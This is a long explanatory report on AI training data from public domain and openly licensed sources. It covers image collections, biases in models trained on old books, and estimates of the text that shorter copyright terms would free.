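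Expired copyright matters more for paintings and drawings. *Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that 32.9% of the images in a web collection used to train an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion contain some kind of artwork. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) examined 100 artists in a set drawn from LAION, the web collection described earlier. The 55 artists whose work it counted as public domain supplied 61% of the pictures. It counted an artist's work as public domain only if the artist had been dead for 95 years, which is stricter than the law in most countries, so the true share is probably higher. A hundred artists are too few to represent all the art on the web, but well-known dead painters clearly account for much of what image models learn about painting.

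### Rights in photographs of old paintings

Jan van Eyck painted the *Arnolfini Portrait* nearly 600 years ago, but according to Copyright Literacy's *THJ v Sheridan* (2024), the National Gallery in London claimed copyright in its photograph of the painting and barred commercial use and adaptation. Few people can get close enough to a famous painting to photograph it well, so the museum with the best photograph largely controls how the image is used.

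American law has given little support to copyright claims over exact photographs of public domain paintings since 1999, when a federal court in New York ruled against the Bridgeman Art Library. Bridgeman had sued the software company Corel for selling a CD-ROM of old master paintings that Bridgeman said included its photographs. The court held that an exact photograph of a flat, public domain painting isn't original enough for copyright. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, but American museums have mostly accepted this one.

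In Europe, the difficulty was that some countries give even unoriginal photographs a separate right, weaker than copyright. Germany's highest civil court relied on that right in 2018 to protect a museum's photographs of its old paintings. Paul Keller of COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, says that most museums already shared such pictures freely, but a few in countries with this right continued to claim rights.

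Under Article 14 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a reproduction of a work of visual art whose copyright has expired gets neither copyright nor a related right, unless the reproduction is itself an original creation. Europeana's *Article 14 National Implementations Overview* confirms that this also rules out the weaker right that some member states give to unoriginal photographs. A photograph of a statue may still qualify for copyright, because the photographer chooses the angle and the light.

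Nobre (2026) found in *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* that member states have widely adopted the rule, but that heritage laws in some of them still restrict faithful copies. Italy is the best-known example, and Wolters Kluwer's *The EU imperative to a free public domain* discusses how its heritage law conflicts with EU law. In 2022 a court in Venice ordered the German company Ravensburger to stop selling jigsaws of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man* without the consent of the museum that owns the drawing. A Stuttgart court held in 2024 that the Italian rules don't apply to sales outside Italy.

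The British position is less settled. In *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal said that copyright requires "free and creative choices", and that work dictated by technical considerations doesn't qualify. Creative Commons' *UK Court Clears Path for Open Culture to Flourish* welcomed the ruling, and the art historian Bendor Grosvenor (2023) wrote that museums could no longer charge for reproductions of old paintings. Cultural Enterprises, which represents museums' commercial operations, replies correctly that the court said "nothing" about photographs of old art; the case concerned the screen layout of trading software. But the test applies to all works, and someone copying a flat painting as exactly as possible has little room for creative choice. A museum would probably lose if it sued over such a photograph, though it would have a better case over a photograph of a sculpture.

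None of these rules requires a museum to photograph its collection or put good files online. Several large museums do so voluntarily under CC0, a legal statement in which an owner gives up all the rights it can. New York's Metropolitan Museum released about 375,000 images this way in 2017, and the Smithsonian released 2.8 million in 2020. CC0 is useful even when a painting is already out of copyright, because it removes any doubt about the copyright in the photograph. One early result was Mitsua Diffusion One, an image generator trained on public domain images and others its makers had permission to use (Willison, 2023). Much of its training data apparently came from museum programmes like the Metropolitan's.

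### The open image collections

The largest collection limited to the public domain and CC0 is Public Domain 12M. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Spawning, the company behind the collection, gathered about 38 million images. Galleries, libraries, archives and museums supplied 23.1 million, the media library Wikimedia Commons 11.3 million, and iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wildlife, 3.2 million. The team took a museum image only if the museum had labelled it as public domain or CC0, so a picture was left out if the museum claimed copyright in it, even if a court would have rejected the claim.

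About a quarter of the images were scans of letters, books and newspapers that contained only text. The team removed these, along with small images, duplicates and the half that a program rated least attractive, which left 12.4 million. The source library therefore still holds millions of free images that another developer might find useful.

Spawning left pictures out of its collection if their licences were share-alike or required a credit to the photographer. Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance* explains that nobody knows whether a generated image can meet those conditions. Other dataset builders accept pictures that require a credit, which makes their collections several times larger.

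| Collection | Images | Why people may use them | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Domain 12M (2024) | 12.4 million | Expired copyright or CC0 | Museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons, iNaturalist |
| CommonCatalog, commercial part (2023) | 26.2 million | Licensed | Flickr |
| CommonCatalog, all (2023) | 67.0 million | Licensed, most of it for non-commercial use only | Flickr |
| GPIC (2026) | 101.2 million | Licensed, CC0 or expired copyright | 88% Flickr, 12% Wikimedia |
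| MONET (2026) | 103.8 million | Mostly web images with no such permission | LAION, other web collections, Flickr, AI models |

No builder reports how many of its images are free because their copyright expired. Such images could make up more than half of Public Domain 12M, since museums, libraries and archives supplied 61% of the original pool. They are probably a small minority in GPIC, because most Flickr pictures are recent. Even the whole pool behind Public Domain 12M is less than 1% the size of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web images.

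*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) distributes the images themselves, each with its licence and credit line, so it doesn't lose pictures over time as LAION's list of links does.

The licence on a whole collection can be misleading, as with the web text in FineWeb. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe the image collection in *MONET* as open and release it under a permissive software licence. But 68% of the images come from LAION and two other web collections, and another 13% were generated by AI models. The team removed pictures from known stock-photo sites but says this does not amount to legal clearance.

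### CommonCanvas and Stable Diffusion 2

*CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) reports the best-known comparison between training on licensed images and training on web images. The team assembled CommonCatalog, a set of licensed images from Flickr, and used it to train models with the same design as Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI had trained on LAION. Human raters saw a prompt with one picture from each model, in random order, and chose the better one.

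When raters compared pictures from CommonCanvas and Stable Diffusion 2, they chose CommonCanvas 37% of the time for the model trained on the commercially usable images and 38% for the one trained on the full set. Equal quality would give 50%, so Stable Diffusion 2 was clearly better. Gokaslan and colleagues then trained a larger version on the full set, with about three times as many parameters. Raters showed no statistically significant preference between that model and Stable Diffusion 2. The larger size made up for the weaker training data, so the result doesn't show that CommonCanvas's training images are as good as Stable Diffusion 2's.

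CommonCanvas's disadvantage more likely came from what its pictures showed and how their captions described them than from the number of images. The model trained on 67 million pictures did hardly better than the one trained on 26 million. When the team trained Stable Diffusion 2's design on random subsets of LAION, automatic quality scores stayed about the same with 1.1 billion, 90 million and 10 million images, and fell only at 1 million. CommonCanvas did worst on faces, paintings and some kinds of photography, although the test captions for those categories came from the web and may have favoured models trained on web captions.

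These models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because few later experiments keep the design fixed while changing the source of the images.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Companies with stock-photo libraries have trained image generators on their own collections. In April 2025 the stock-image company Freepik and its partner Fal.ai released F Lite, a downloadable image generator. According to Freepik's *F Lite*, they trained it on 80 million images from Freepik's library. PetaPixel's *Freepik’s AI Image Generator Was Not Trained on Stolen Images* (2025) lists Adobe, Bria, Getty Images, Moonvalley and Shutterstock among other companies that have models trained on licensed images. ETCentric's *Freepik Introduces a Responsibly Trained AI Image Generator* notes that Freepik did not claim to outperform leading generators such as Midjourney. Because these models depend on contracts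 with photographers, the copyright term hardly affects them, and outsiders can't reuse the training images.

GPIC has made stronger tests possible with free images. Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, trained a family of models called Halcyon on it, the largest with four billion parameters. They measured quality by the Fréchet distance,

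FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where a separate network converts each picture to a list of numbers, μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of those numbers for generated pictures, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are the same for real ones. Lower is better. A sample of 50,000 real GPIC images scores 7.4 against the million test images, and the largest Halcyon model scores 28.4. Since the test images also come from Flickr and Wikimedia, the measure can't detect subjects that the whole collection lacks.

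Two other tests check whether pictures match their prompts. GenEval covers objects, colours, numbers and positions, and DPG-Bench uses longer descriptions. The largest Halcyon model scored 56.4 on GenEval and 77.9 on DPG-Bench. Jasper Research's *MONET* (2026) reports 74 and 85.6 for a model of about the same size, trained on a similar number of images, mostly from the web.

That gap may have causes other than licences. Halcyon was trained on each image once, at 256 by 256 pixels. MONET includes millions of images from other generators, and Aubin and colleagues found that training on moderate amounts of these helps a model's pictures match their prompts. The choice of model also has a large effect. When trained on the same GPIC images, two rival designs with generators of around a billion parameters scored 30 and 43 on GenEval, while a Halcyon model with 1.6 billion scored 53. Free images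 are now enough to train a competent generator, but nobody has yet measured how much better the same generator would be if trained on web images.

### What they cannot draw

A model trained only on works whose copyright has expired can't learn what a smartphone looks like. Spawning trained its model, Public Diffusion, on public domain images. In the company's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, an interviewer asked about modern cities, neon lights and pop art. Jordan Meyer first raised the more basic difficulty of getting good image quality from so few pictures. He found CommonCanvas's photographs "washy" and its paintings short of detail, though he was promoting a competing model.

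CC0 photographs can supply images of modern cities and neon lights, because anyone can take such a photograph today and give it away. Recent art is harder to replace. Andy Warhol died in 1987, so his paintings stay in copyright through 2057 in life-plus-70 countries. A model could still learn something of his style from openly licensed work by his imitators.

CommonCanvas also drew celebrities less accurately than Stable Diffusion 2. This may be an advantage for privacy, as Gokaslan and colleagues point out, but a magazine that wants a caricature of a politician would see it as a defect.

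### Captions written by other models

Free pictures seldom come with the captions an image generator needs. Fewer than a third of the images in CommonCatalog had any text attached, and often it was just a title or a web address. The team used a model called BLIP-2 to describe all of them, which took about 1,120 hours of processor time. GPIC's builders used a newer model, Qwen3-VL, to write descriptions of different lengths so that the generator could learn to follow both short and long prompts.

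BLIP-2 was trained on LAION, so CommonCanvas depends indirectly on web images, much as talkie depends on Claude's grading. Its text encoder, which interprets the user's prompt, also depends on them. Gokaslan and colleagues argue that the captions create little legal risk because short phrases usually get no copyright. Halcyon has no borrowed encoder and learned language only from its captions. Adding text-only training before a full round of image training didn't help. The Fréchet distance was 49.2 with it and 48.0 without it. A developer can therefore avoid borrowing a text encoder with no apparent loss of image quality, but Halcyon's captions still came from Qwen3-VL.

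A captioning model may also label an old painting with the name of a living artist whose work the painting resembles. A generator trained on such captions would then respond to the artist's name as if it had trained on the artist's pictures. To prevent this, Spawning checked its captions against a list of artists and removed the names of those still alive after 1954.

### Whether they still produce protected characters

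Gokaslan and colleagues expected machine-written captions to make copying less likely. BLIP-2 might caption a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog, so the image generator would learn about cartoon dogs without learning the name. In their examples, Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa from *Frozen* when given her name, and a small CommonCanvas model didn't. But prompts that only hinted at her, such as "ice princess", sometimes produced a close likeness from CommonCanvas too.

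In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) got clearer failures from a larger CommonCanvas model trained only on the commercially usable images. When prompted with the characters' names, the model drew recognisable versions of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Iron Man and Mickey Mouse. They chose which examples to show and don't report how often the model succeeds, so the pictures prove only that it can draw these characters.

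The 26 million Flickr photographs used for training probably include toys, murals and costumes depicting these characters, although Alkhatib and colleagues say the training images contained none of them. A photographer can license a picture of someone dressed as Spider-Man, but the licence doesn't cover Marvel's rights in the character. The text encoder, which was trained on web data, may then help connect the name to the costume.

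The version of Mickey Mouse in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the US public domain in 2024, so Americans can copy it, but later versions of the character are still in copyright.

Training on free images lowers the risk of infringing output but doesn't remove it. Getty Images, which sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, trains its own generator on licensed data. AIwire (2025) reports that Getty also blocks prompts for known brands, logos and celebrities.

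## How the age of public domain works biases models

In the United States, the newest books whose copyright has expired are almost a century old. A model trained only on such books has no information about later events or words coined since. It also learns the opinions that writers of the time published, including opinions about race and women that most readers now reject. Its training text comes mostly from people whose work a publisher printed, a library bought and someone later scanned.

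These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. Adding modern newspapers to the corpus would teach the model about television, but it would not recover the views of a Victorian housemaid who was never published.

The gap in knowledge is the easiest to measure. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated how hard each was to predict for talkie, their model with a 1930 cutoff. The difficulty rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Modern models have the same weakness, but it starts at a later date. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that talkie needed 41% more bits per byte for material from after its cutoff than for material from before it, and that Meta's Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is 2023, needed 42% more.

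### Levendowski's argument

Copyright law pushes developers towards biased text, as Levendowski argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018). A large company can gather text from its own users, as Facebook does, or buy it, as IBM has. A newcomer can't do either and fears a lawsuit if it copies protected works, so it uses what Levendowski calls "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a legal claim.

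Her main example is a set of 1.6 million emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. A US regulator put them online in 2003. Some are still in copyright, but former employees are very unlikely to sue. Researchers have used the emails to train spam filters and much else, even though staff at one Texas company are a poor sample of how people write.

Levendowski puts public domain books in the same category. When she was writing, the US public domain cutoff was 1922, and she described the literature up to then as wealthier, whiter and more Western than today's. Her example is the word "queer", which was already an insult for gay men in 1894. A model trained only on books from before 1923 would have no examples of gay people reclaiming the word, and would be of little use to a teenager asking whether the word applied to her.

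New, openly licensed text can be skewed too. A 2011 survey found that 8.5% of Wikipedia's editors were women, though other researchers put the figure at about 16%. Levendowski found that Wikipedia had nearly 4,000 words on the American football player Rob Gronkowski but no article on Stanleyetta Titus, one of the first women admitted to the New York bar.

She proposes fair use as the remedy. If training on protected works is lawful, developers can add enough of them to dilute the skewed sources, and can choose works that fill particular gaps. She accepts that protected works are also biased.

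The legal scholar Michael Carroll, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2019, broadly agreed with it but found parts of the fair use analysis underdeveloped. He asked how much of a training set someone investigating bias could lawfully publish. He also noted Benjamin Sobel's contrary argument that fair use should be harder to claim when a developer trains on creative works to produce competing ones. Carroll wasn't persuaded, but Judge Chhabria later took a similar concern seriously in the case against Meta.

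### What developers did instead

Levendowski's article opens with an example of bias that came from modern, copyrighted journalism rather than public domain works. Google's word2vec, released in 2013, represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers found that it completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Google had trained it on recent news articles, which Levendowski says the company had licensed.

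The largest developers also took far more legal risk than she expected, copying protected books in bulk, many of them from pirate sites. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) checked 593 popular novels from 1950 to 2019 against two collections that developers have used. Books3, the pirated one, had 59% of the novels from the 1950s and 92% of those from the 2000s. Project Gutenberg had less than 8% of the novels from any decade.

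Her account fits the builders of open models much better. Polay, Farr and Jack report in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, told a podcast that the team wanted to release everything publicly and that 1930 was the latest date with "almost zero legal headaches". Fair use is a weak remedy for these builders because a ruling that allows training doesn't allow anyone to republish the books, so Carroll's question about publishing training data matters most to them.

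A larger supply of modern text has not removed stereotypes either. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested eleven models on stereotypes about Africans. Nine significantly preferred the stereotyped associations, with preference ratios between 0.63 and 0.78, where 0.5 would be neutral. GPT-2 Large, from 2019, scored 0.69. Llama 3.2 3B, from 2024 and trained on vastly more text, scored 0.78, the highest of the eleven. The newer models in the test were small, so the largest commercial ones may do better, but they still stereotype. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) gave ten models phrases about things like dolls or action figures and tested whether they inferred the writer's gender. Stereotyping was common but varied widely between models.

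Text whose copyright has expired has no neutral alternative. A developer who replaces it with web text gets newer prejudices, usually expressed more mildly, along with facts the old books lack.

### Measuring the attitudes of a period

Before large language models, researchers studied old attitudes with word vectors like those of word2vec. They train the vectors on text from one period and then check which words end up close together. For a word *w*, such as "career", they calculate

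s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where *a* runs over a list of female words, *b* runs over a list of male words, and the cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. A negative result means that the period's writers used "career" more in the way they used words for men. Repeating the calculation for each decade shows how the association changed. A 2018 study by Nikhil Garg and others followed American stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities through the twentieth century in this way.

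Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, used the method on 5.9 million sentences from Caribbean newspapers, mostly from 1770 to the 1870s. They found the familiar stereotypes about men and women only in descriptions of white people. Their counts of who appears at all are even more telling:

| People mentioned in the newspapers | Number | Share of all |
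|---|---|---|
| All | 601,468 | 100% |
| Men | 387,292 | 64% |
| Women | 78,821 | 13% |
| Identified as non-white | 8,525 | 1.4% |
| Non-white women | 1,548 | 0.3% |

(The software could not determine the sex of the rest.)

Most people in these colonies were of African descent. The counts are rough because the software labeled everyone as white unless the text indicated otherwise, and it labeled some ships as women. In a hand-checked sample of 56, about 80% of the labels were right. Even with a large error in the counts, people of African descent would still be almost absent from the colonies' newspapers.

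Madhusudan and colleagues took a newer approach. They sorted their novels by decade, gave existing models further training on one decade at a time, and asked each resulting model to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". They collected 50 completions per prompt and had GPT-4 classify them. These are some of the results for Llama 3 70B:

| Completion | 1950s novels | 1980s novels | 2010s novels |
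|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is a woman | 8% | 4% | 22% |
| Chief executive is a man | 60% | 62% | 42% |
| Mathematician is Black | 28% | 22% | 6% |
| Mathematician is white | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Person defacing a monument is Muslim | 22% | 36% | 48% |

Later novels made the model more likely to depict a woman in charge, but also more likely to depict a Muslim vandal, so newer text is evidently not less prejudiced on every subject.

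The individual figures need caution. With 50 completions, the rise from 8% to 22% is from four answers to eleven, which is close to what chance could produce. Black mathematicians appear less often partly because the completions mention race of any kind less often. The models had also learned from modern text before they were trained on the novels. The word "CEO" doesn't appear in the 1950s books, so some of the 1950s model's associations with chief executives must come from that earlier training. The same is probably true of the Black mathematicians in its answers, since such characters can't have been common in the bestsellers of 1955. Training a model from scratch on one period avoids this problem, but nobody has done so for each decade.

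Standard bias tests don't work well on models trained from scratch on old text, because the tests describe today's stereotypes in today's language. *Wieszcz-XIX* therefore gives its models, trained on pre-1918 Polish text, openings that mention no group and checks whether the continuations do. The larger model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4% of 2,577 continuations, and the smaller in 12.8%. These figures include neutral mentions as well as hostile ones, so a human reader with a written definition has to decide which are prejudiced.

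### Whose books Harvard collected

The Harvard books that supplied much of talkie's training text reflect what a great university library considered worth buying. By Cargnelutti and colleagues' count, 44% of the tokens are English, 17% German and 14% French. Latin comes fifth, with 7.7 billion tokens, ahead of Spanish with 5.4 billion. Hebrew is the only one of the ten largest languages that originated outside Europe. The team's software detected 379 languages, but only 17 have more than a billion tokens.

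The collection is also uneven by subject. Of its volumes, 24% are on language and literature, 13% on law, 12% on philosophy, psychology and religion, and 11% on science. Only 3% are on medicine and less than 2% on technology, which has less than a seventh as many volumes as law. A small model assigned these subjects from catalogue entries, and nobody has checked them volume by volume, but the broad pattern is clear enough.

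These imbalances come from what libraries chose to collect, not from the copyright term. If a library favored European law over Asian newspapers in 1900, every corpus built from its collection has the same imbalance.

### The dispute over talkie

Jacob Polay and Jessica Jack, doctoral students in history, and Chloë Farr, a doctoral student in computer science, published a critique of the language model talkie in 2026. When asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, the model answered no and argued for separate schooling. It also described women as intellectually inferior to men. The critics mainly object that talkie's website presents such answers as the voice of 1930, when they come from the part of society whose writing was published.

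The critics blame the choice of sources. The corpus appears to contain only printed English, which leaves out handwriting and other languages, and the developers had not released a list of its contents. Five months before the release, Farr asked two of the developers how they would decide what to include and how they would acknowledge what was missing. She reports that they showed only vague interest. After the release, the team added a second model that hides offensive answers behind a button marked "Show it anyway". The critics would prefer a notice explaining that an answer gives a narrow view of the past, and they want archivists and historians to help design future models.

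Levine and colleagues warned from the start that talkie "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on" and could offend people. They used only English texts because they could check those sources themselves, and they call adding other languages a high priority, partly to broaden the range of perspectives. According to Polay and colleagues, the talkie team described the usual training against offensive answers as putting a thumb on the scale.

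That reluctance is reasonable in a research tool, because someone studying what American newspapers printed about race would learn little from a model trained to be polite. The critics are right, however, that the choice of corpus had already biased the model. Publishing a list of sources would answer much of their complaint without changing the model, and copyright doesn't prevent it. But by the critics' own account, the sources needed for a fully representative corpus don't exist in machine-readable form.

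### How modern models misrepresent the past

Training on recent text produces the opposite distortion. A student who asks a modern chatbot what Victorians thought may get a caricature. *Chronologic* measures this distortion with 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies whose perspective the answer should take. One asks how important the British official Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian might have put it in 1922. The correct answer, from the real author, credits Indians, who had founded a college before Macaulay wrote his memorandum. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 official report that credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic period writing, so a model can't succeed merely by imitating old prose.

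A model can be scored on whether it assigns a higher probability to the authentic answer than to the false ones. On this test, talkie did best. It picked the authentic text in 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin, which has the same design but was trained on web pages. On questions that call for an original passage, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%.

The order changes when the models write answers themselves:

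| Model | Fit of written passages | Knowledge | Error in apparent date, years | Resemblance to authentic prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, trained further on period text | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
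| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

On the scale for written passages, authentic answers average 90, and the best models score about 18 points lower. GPT-4o's prose seemed to date from 79 years after the intended period. GPT-6 Astra gets the decade nearly right but exaggerates how the period differed from today. Models of its generation fill Victorian dialogue with "thee" and "thou" and make female characters too pious.

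When researchers showed reasoning models their own poor answers beside the authentic ones, the models chose the authentic text 71% to 84% of the time. *Chronologic* concludes that convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on what they know about the past, and that these models may not need to be kept ignorant of the present. A model like talkie is still better for studying how likely a statement was in a given period, because a single plausible answer shows little about what else people might have written.

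### What developers can correct

Mixing modern text into the training data is the simplest remedy for outdated facts, and the builders of general-purpose open models such as Comma already do it. This works less well for novels and journalism, because little modern text of either kind is openly licensed.

Developers can also filter out hostile passages, but filters designed for the web work poorly on old books. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found that one such filter penalised capital letters and ordinary words such as "army". In one newspaper collection, a word that many blocklists include as an insult to women always referred to female animals. Web filters also do badly on modern text, where blocking pornography also removes writing by gay people and writing in African American English.

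Arnett and colleagues had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from Common Corpus, from 0 to 3, for violence and for prejudice about race, sex, religion and disability. They then trained a small, fast classifier called Celadon on the ratings. In each category except violence, the model generally scored fewer than 5% of passages above zero. The real share may be higher, since the instructions set a high threshold and the researchers compared the ratings with human judgments of only 15 passages.

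The team adds up the five scores. It usually leaves a passage alone if the total is 3 or less, adds a content warning if it is 4 to 6, and has a language model rewrite the passage if it is 7 or more. A passage that totals 3 still gets a warning if all three points come from one category, as with an article that openly promotes racial hatred but offends in no other way. Keeping the passage with a warning preserves the evidence and may help a model learn to discuss it. A rewritten passage is no longer a historical document, which hardly matters for a customer service chatbot but makes the text useless for research on the period.

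Filters of this kind do not detect what is missing from a collection, so a set of novels in which every doctor is a man can pass with a score of zero.

Reweighting, or showing the model some texts more often than others, deals with absences a little better. To raise non-white people from 1.4% to 10% of those mentioned in the Caribbean newspapers, a developer would have to repeat the relevant passages about eight times. The model would then train on more mentions of these people, but still mostly as colonial newspapers described them. Searching for other authors is more effective. *Chronologic* sought out works by women, a memoir by a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books printed in Asian cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. All of these were in the public domain, but a random sample would have included few of them.

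Further training after the main stage can change a model's style using surprisingly little text. Training on period writing raised GPT-4.1's resemblance to authentic prose from 11.9 to 88.4, but lowered its score on fill-in-the-gap questions from 65.6 to 38.9. Developers can also use further training to make a model trained on old books avoid slurs and disclose that its information is out of date. Further training can't restore the experience of people who left no text. Its effects are also easy to reverse in models that anyone can download, so Arnett and colleagues prefer to clean the corpus before the main training.

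### Whether a later cutoff would add missing voices

Levendowski is right that published writing has become more diverse since the 1920s. A cutoff of 1960 would add Zora Neale Hurston's *Their Eyes Were Watching God* (1937), Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* (1952) and Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* (1958) to the American public domain. It would also add far more books by the kinds of author who already dominate it. Most authors on Madhusudan and colleagues' list of bestsellers, which starts in 1950, are white, and men outnumber women by a margin that narrows only in recent decades. Bestseller lists are an unusually narrow sample, so a whole library from the same years would be somewhat more diverse.

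A later cutoff would bring newer facts and vocabulary. Its effect on attitudes would be mixed, as the rise of the Muslim vandal stereotype suggests. Whose writing a model learned from would depend on which of the newly available books people scanned. If builders drew on the same few university libraries, they would mostly get newer books from the same collections. Material from small presses and community newspapers could add other voices, but someone would have to find it.

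Many of the missing voices are in unpublished letters, diaries and court records. In the United States, most unpublished papers by people who died before 1956 are already out of copyright. They are absent from training data because libraries haven't scanned them or, as Polay and colleagues point out, because nobody has transcribed the handwriting.

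## What other copyright terms would release

With a flat copyright term of T years from publication, the cutoff year in year Y is Y − T − 1. The 1 accounts for copyrights lasting until the end of December. In 2026, the current American term of 95 years gives a cutoff of 2026 − 95 − 1 = 1930. For terms based on the author's life, the same subtraction gives the latest year of death.

| Term | What is free in 2026 | Examples of what it would add |
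|---|---|---|
| 95 years | Works published by 1930 | (current US rule for older works) |
| 75 years | Works published by 1950 | *Gone with the Wind* (1936), *Native Son* (1940) |
| 56 years | Works published by 1969 | *The Catcher in the Rye* (1951), *Silent Spring* (1962) |
| 28 years | Works published by 1997 | *Beloved* (1987), the first books on Python (1996) |
| 14 years | Works published by 2011 | *The Hunger Games* (2008), early blogs |
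| Life plus 70 | Works by people who died by 1955 | (current EU rule) |
| Life plus 50 | Works by people who died by 1975 | Hannah Arendt, J. R. R. Tolkien |

All the flat terms come from American law, which used such terms for the country's first 188 years (Samuelson, 2016). Life-based terms are harder to compare because they depend on how long authors live after publishing. If an author publishes a book at 45 and dies at 75, life plus 50 protects it for 80 years and life plus 70 for 100.

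Only a term of 35 years or less would have released any web pages by 2026. Going back to a term of 75 or even 56 years would release books, magazines and newspapers, but none of the web text that fills most training sets.

### Turning years into tokens

The amount of text a shorter term would release is roughly

tokens = titles published × share newly free × share scanned × tokens per volume

None of these numbers is known exactly, so the estimates below are ranges. They cover only American books and assume that the new term applies to existing works.

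Macmillan's table of American book production lists 10,027 titles published in 1930, 11,022 in 1950, 36,071 in 1970 and 68,175 in 1996. Linear interpolation for the missing years gives totals of about 186,000 titles for 1931–1950, 362,000 for 1951–1969, 1.31 million for 1970–1997 and 2.1 million for 1998–2011.

Most American books from 1931 to 1963 are already in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyrights. A shorter term would legally release only the remaining quarter to a third. Copyrights on books from 1964 to 1977 all renewed automatically, so a 56-year term would release every book from 1964 to 1969.

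By 2016, the number of American books from 1923 to 1963 that HathiTrust's reviewers had examined was nearly half the number of registrations the New York Public Library counted. The low estimate of the share of books scanned is therefore 50%. The high estimate of 80% is a guess.

**Tokens per volume.** The Harvard books average about 245,000. Recent books are probably shorter, so the low estimate is 150,000.

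A return to a 75-year term would release an estimated 3.5 billion to 12 billion tokens. The low estimate is 186,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 150,000, and the high estimate is 186,000 × 0.33 × 0.8 × 245,000.

If the 1909 rule of 28 years plus a 28-year renewal applied today, it would free every book published through 1969 and every unrenewed book from 1970 to 1997. Nobody can know how many of those later books would have been renewed, so this estimate uses a rate of 25% to 50%. That is up to twice the historical rate for books, because a publisher could now renew its whole list online and AI companies have given old books some licensing value. At those rates, the rule would free 655,000 to 982,000 titles from 1970 to 1997, plus 172,000 from 1964 to 1969 and 94,000 to 124,000 older books whose owners did renew.

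| Term, applied to existing works | American titles newly free | Tokens in scanned copies |
|---|---|---|
| 75 years | 47,000–61,000 | 3.5–12 billion |
| 56 years | 270,000–300,000 | 20–58 billion |
| 28 + 28 years | 0.9–1.3 million | 70–250 billion |
| 28 years | 1.6 million | 120–310 billion |
| 14 years | 3.7 million | 280–730 billion |

The title counts are probably too low because, according to *U.S. Book Production* in McSweeney's, before 1997 they mostly left out small-press books, self-published books and inexpensive editions. Writers Write's *R.R. Bowker Releases U.S. Book Production Statistics* gives totals from Bowker, which compiles the trade's figures. Bowker counted 1.3 million American books for the hundred years before 1980, the same number the straight-line method gives. But it counted almost 2 million from 1980 to 2001, while the method gives only 1.3 million for that period.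 The estimates for the shortest terms could therefore be about a third too low.

A 75-year term would have a larger effect in practice than the table suggests, because it would also settle the status of some 125,000 to 140,000 other titles from 1931 to 1950. These titles are legally free, but libraries often keep them closed because nobody has checked their copyright status. Scans of them hold another 9 to 27 billion tokens, some of which are already open. The 1909 rule would do the same for everything up to 1969, but someone would have to check every book from 1970 to 1997 for renewal.

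### Foreign books and the size of the library

Most of the scanned volumes that become free each January aren't American trade books. On 1 January 2026, HathiTrust opened more than 78,000 volumes from 1930, according to its *A Remarkable Year Exploring New Public Domain Titles from 1930*. That is nearly eight times the number of titles American publishers issued that year, though the 78,000 may include the 20,000 or so volumes that were already open. The other volumes presumably include foreign books, magazines and second copies.

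The counts for other years were lower, at more than 42,000 volumes for 1926 (infoDOCKET, 2021, *HathiTrust Provides Sneak Peek of Public Domain Items Opening in January 2022*) and more than 61,000 for 1927 (Price, 2022, *HathiTrust Provides Sneak Peek of Material Entering Public Domain*). If each year from 1931 to 1950 has 42,000 to 78,000 volumes, a 75-year term that also covered foreign works would release 0.8 to 1.6 million volumes, with 130 to 380 billion tokens. That is at least ten times the estimate for American books alone. Whether Congress could shorten copyright in foreign works depends on treaties.

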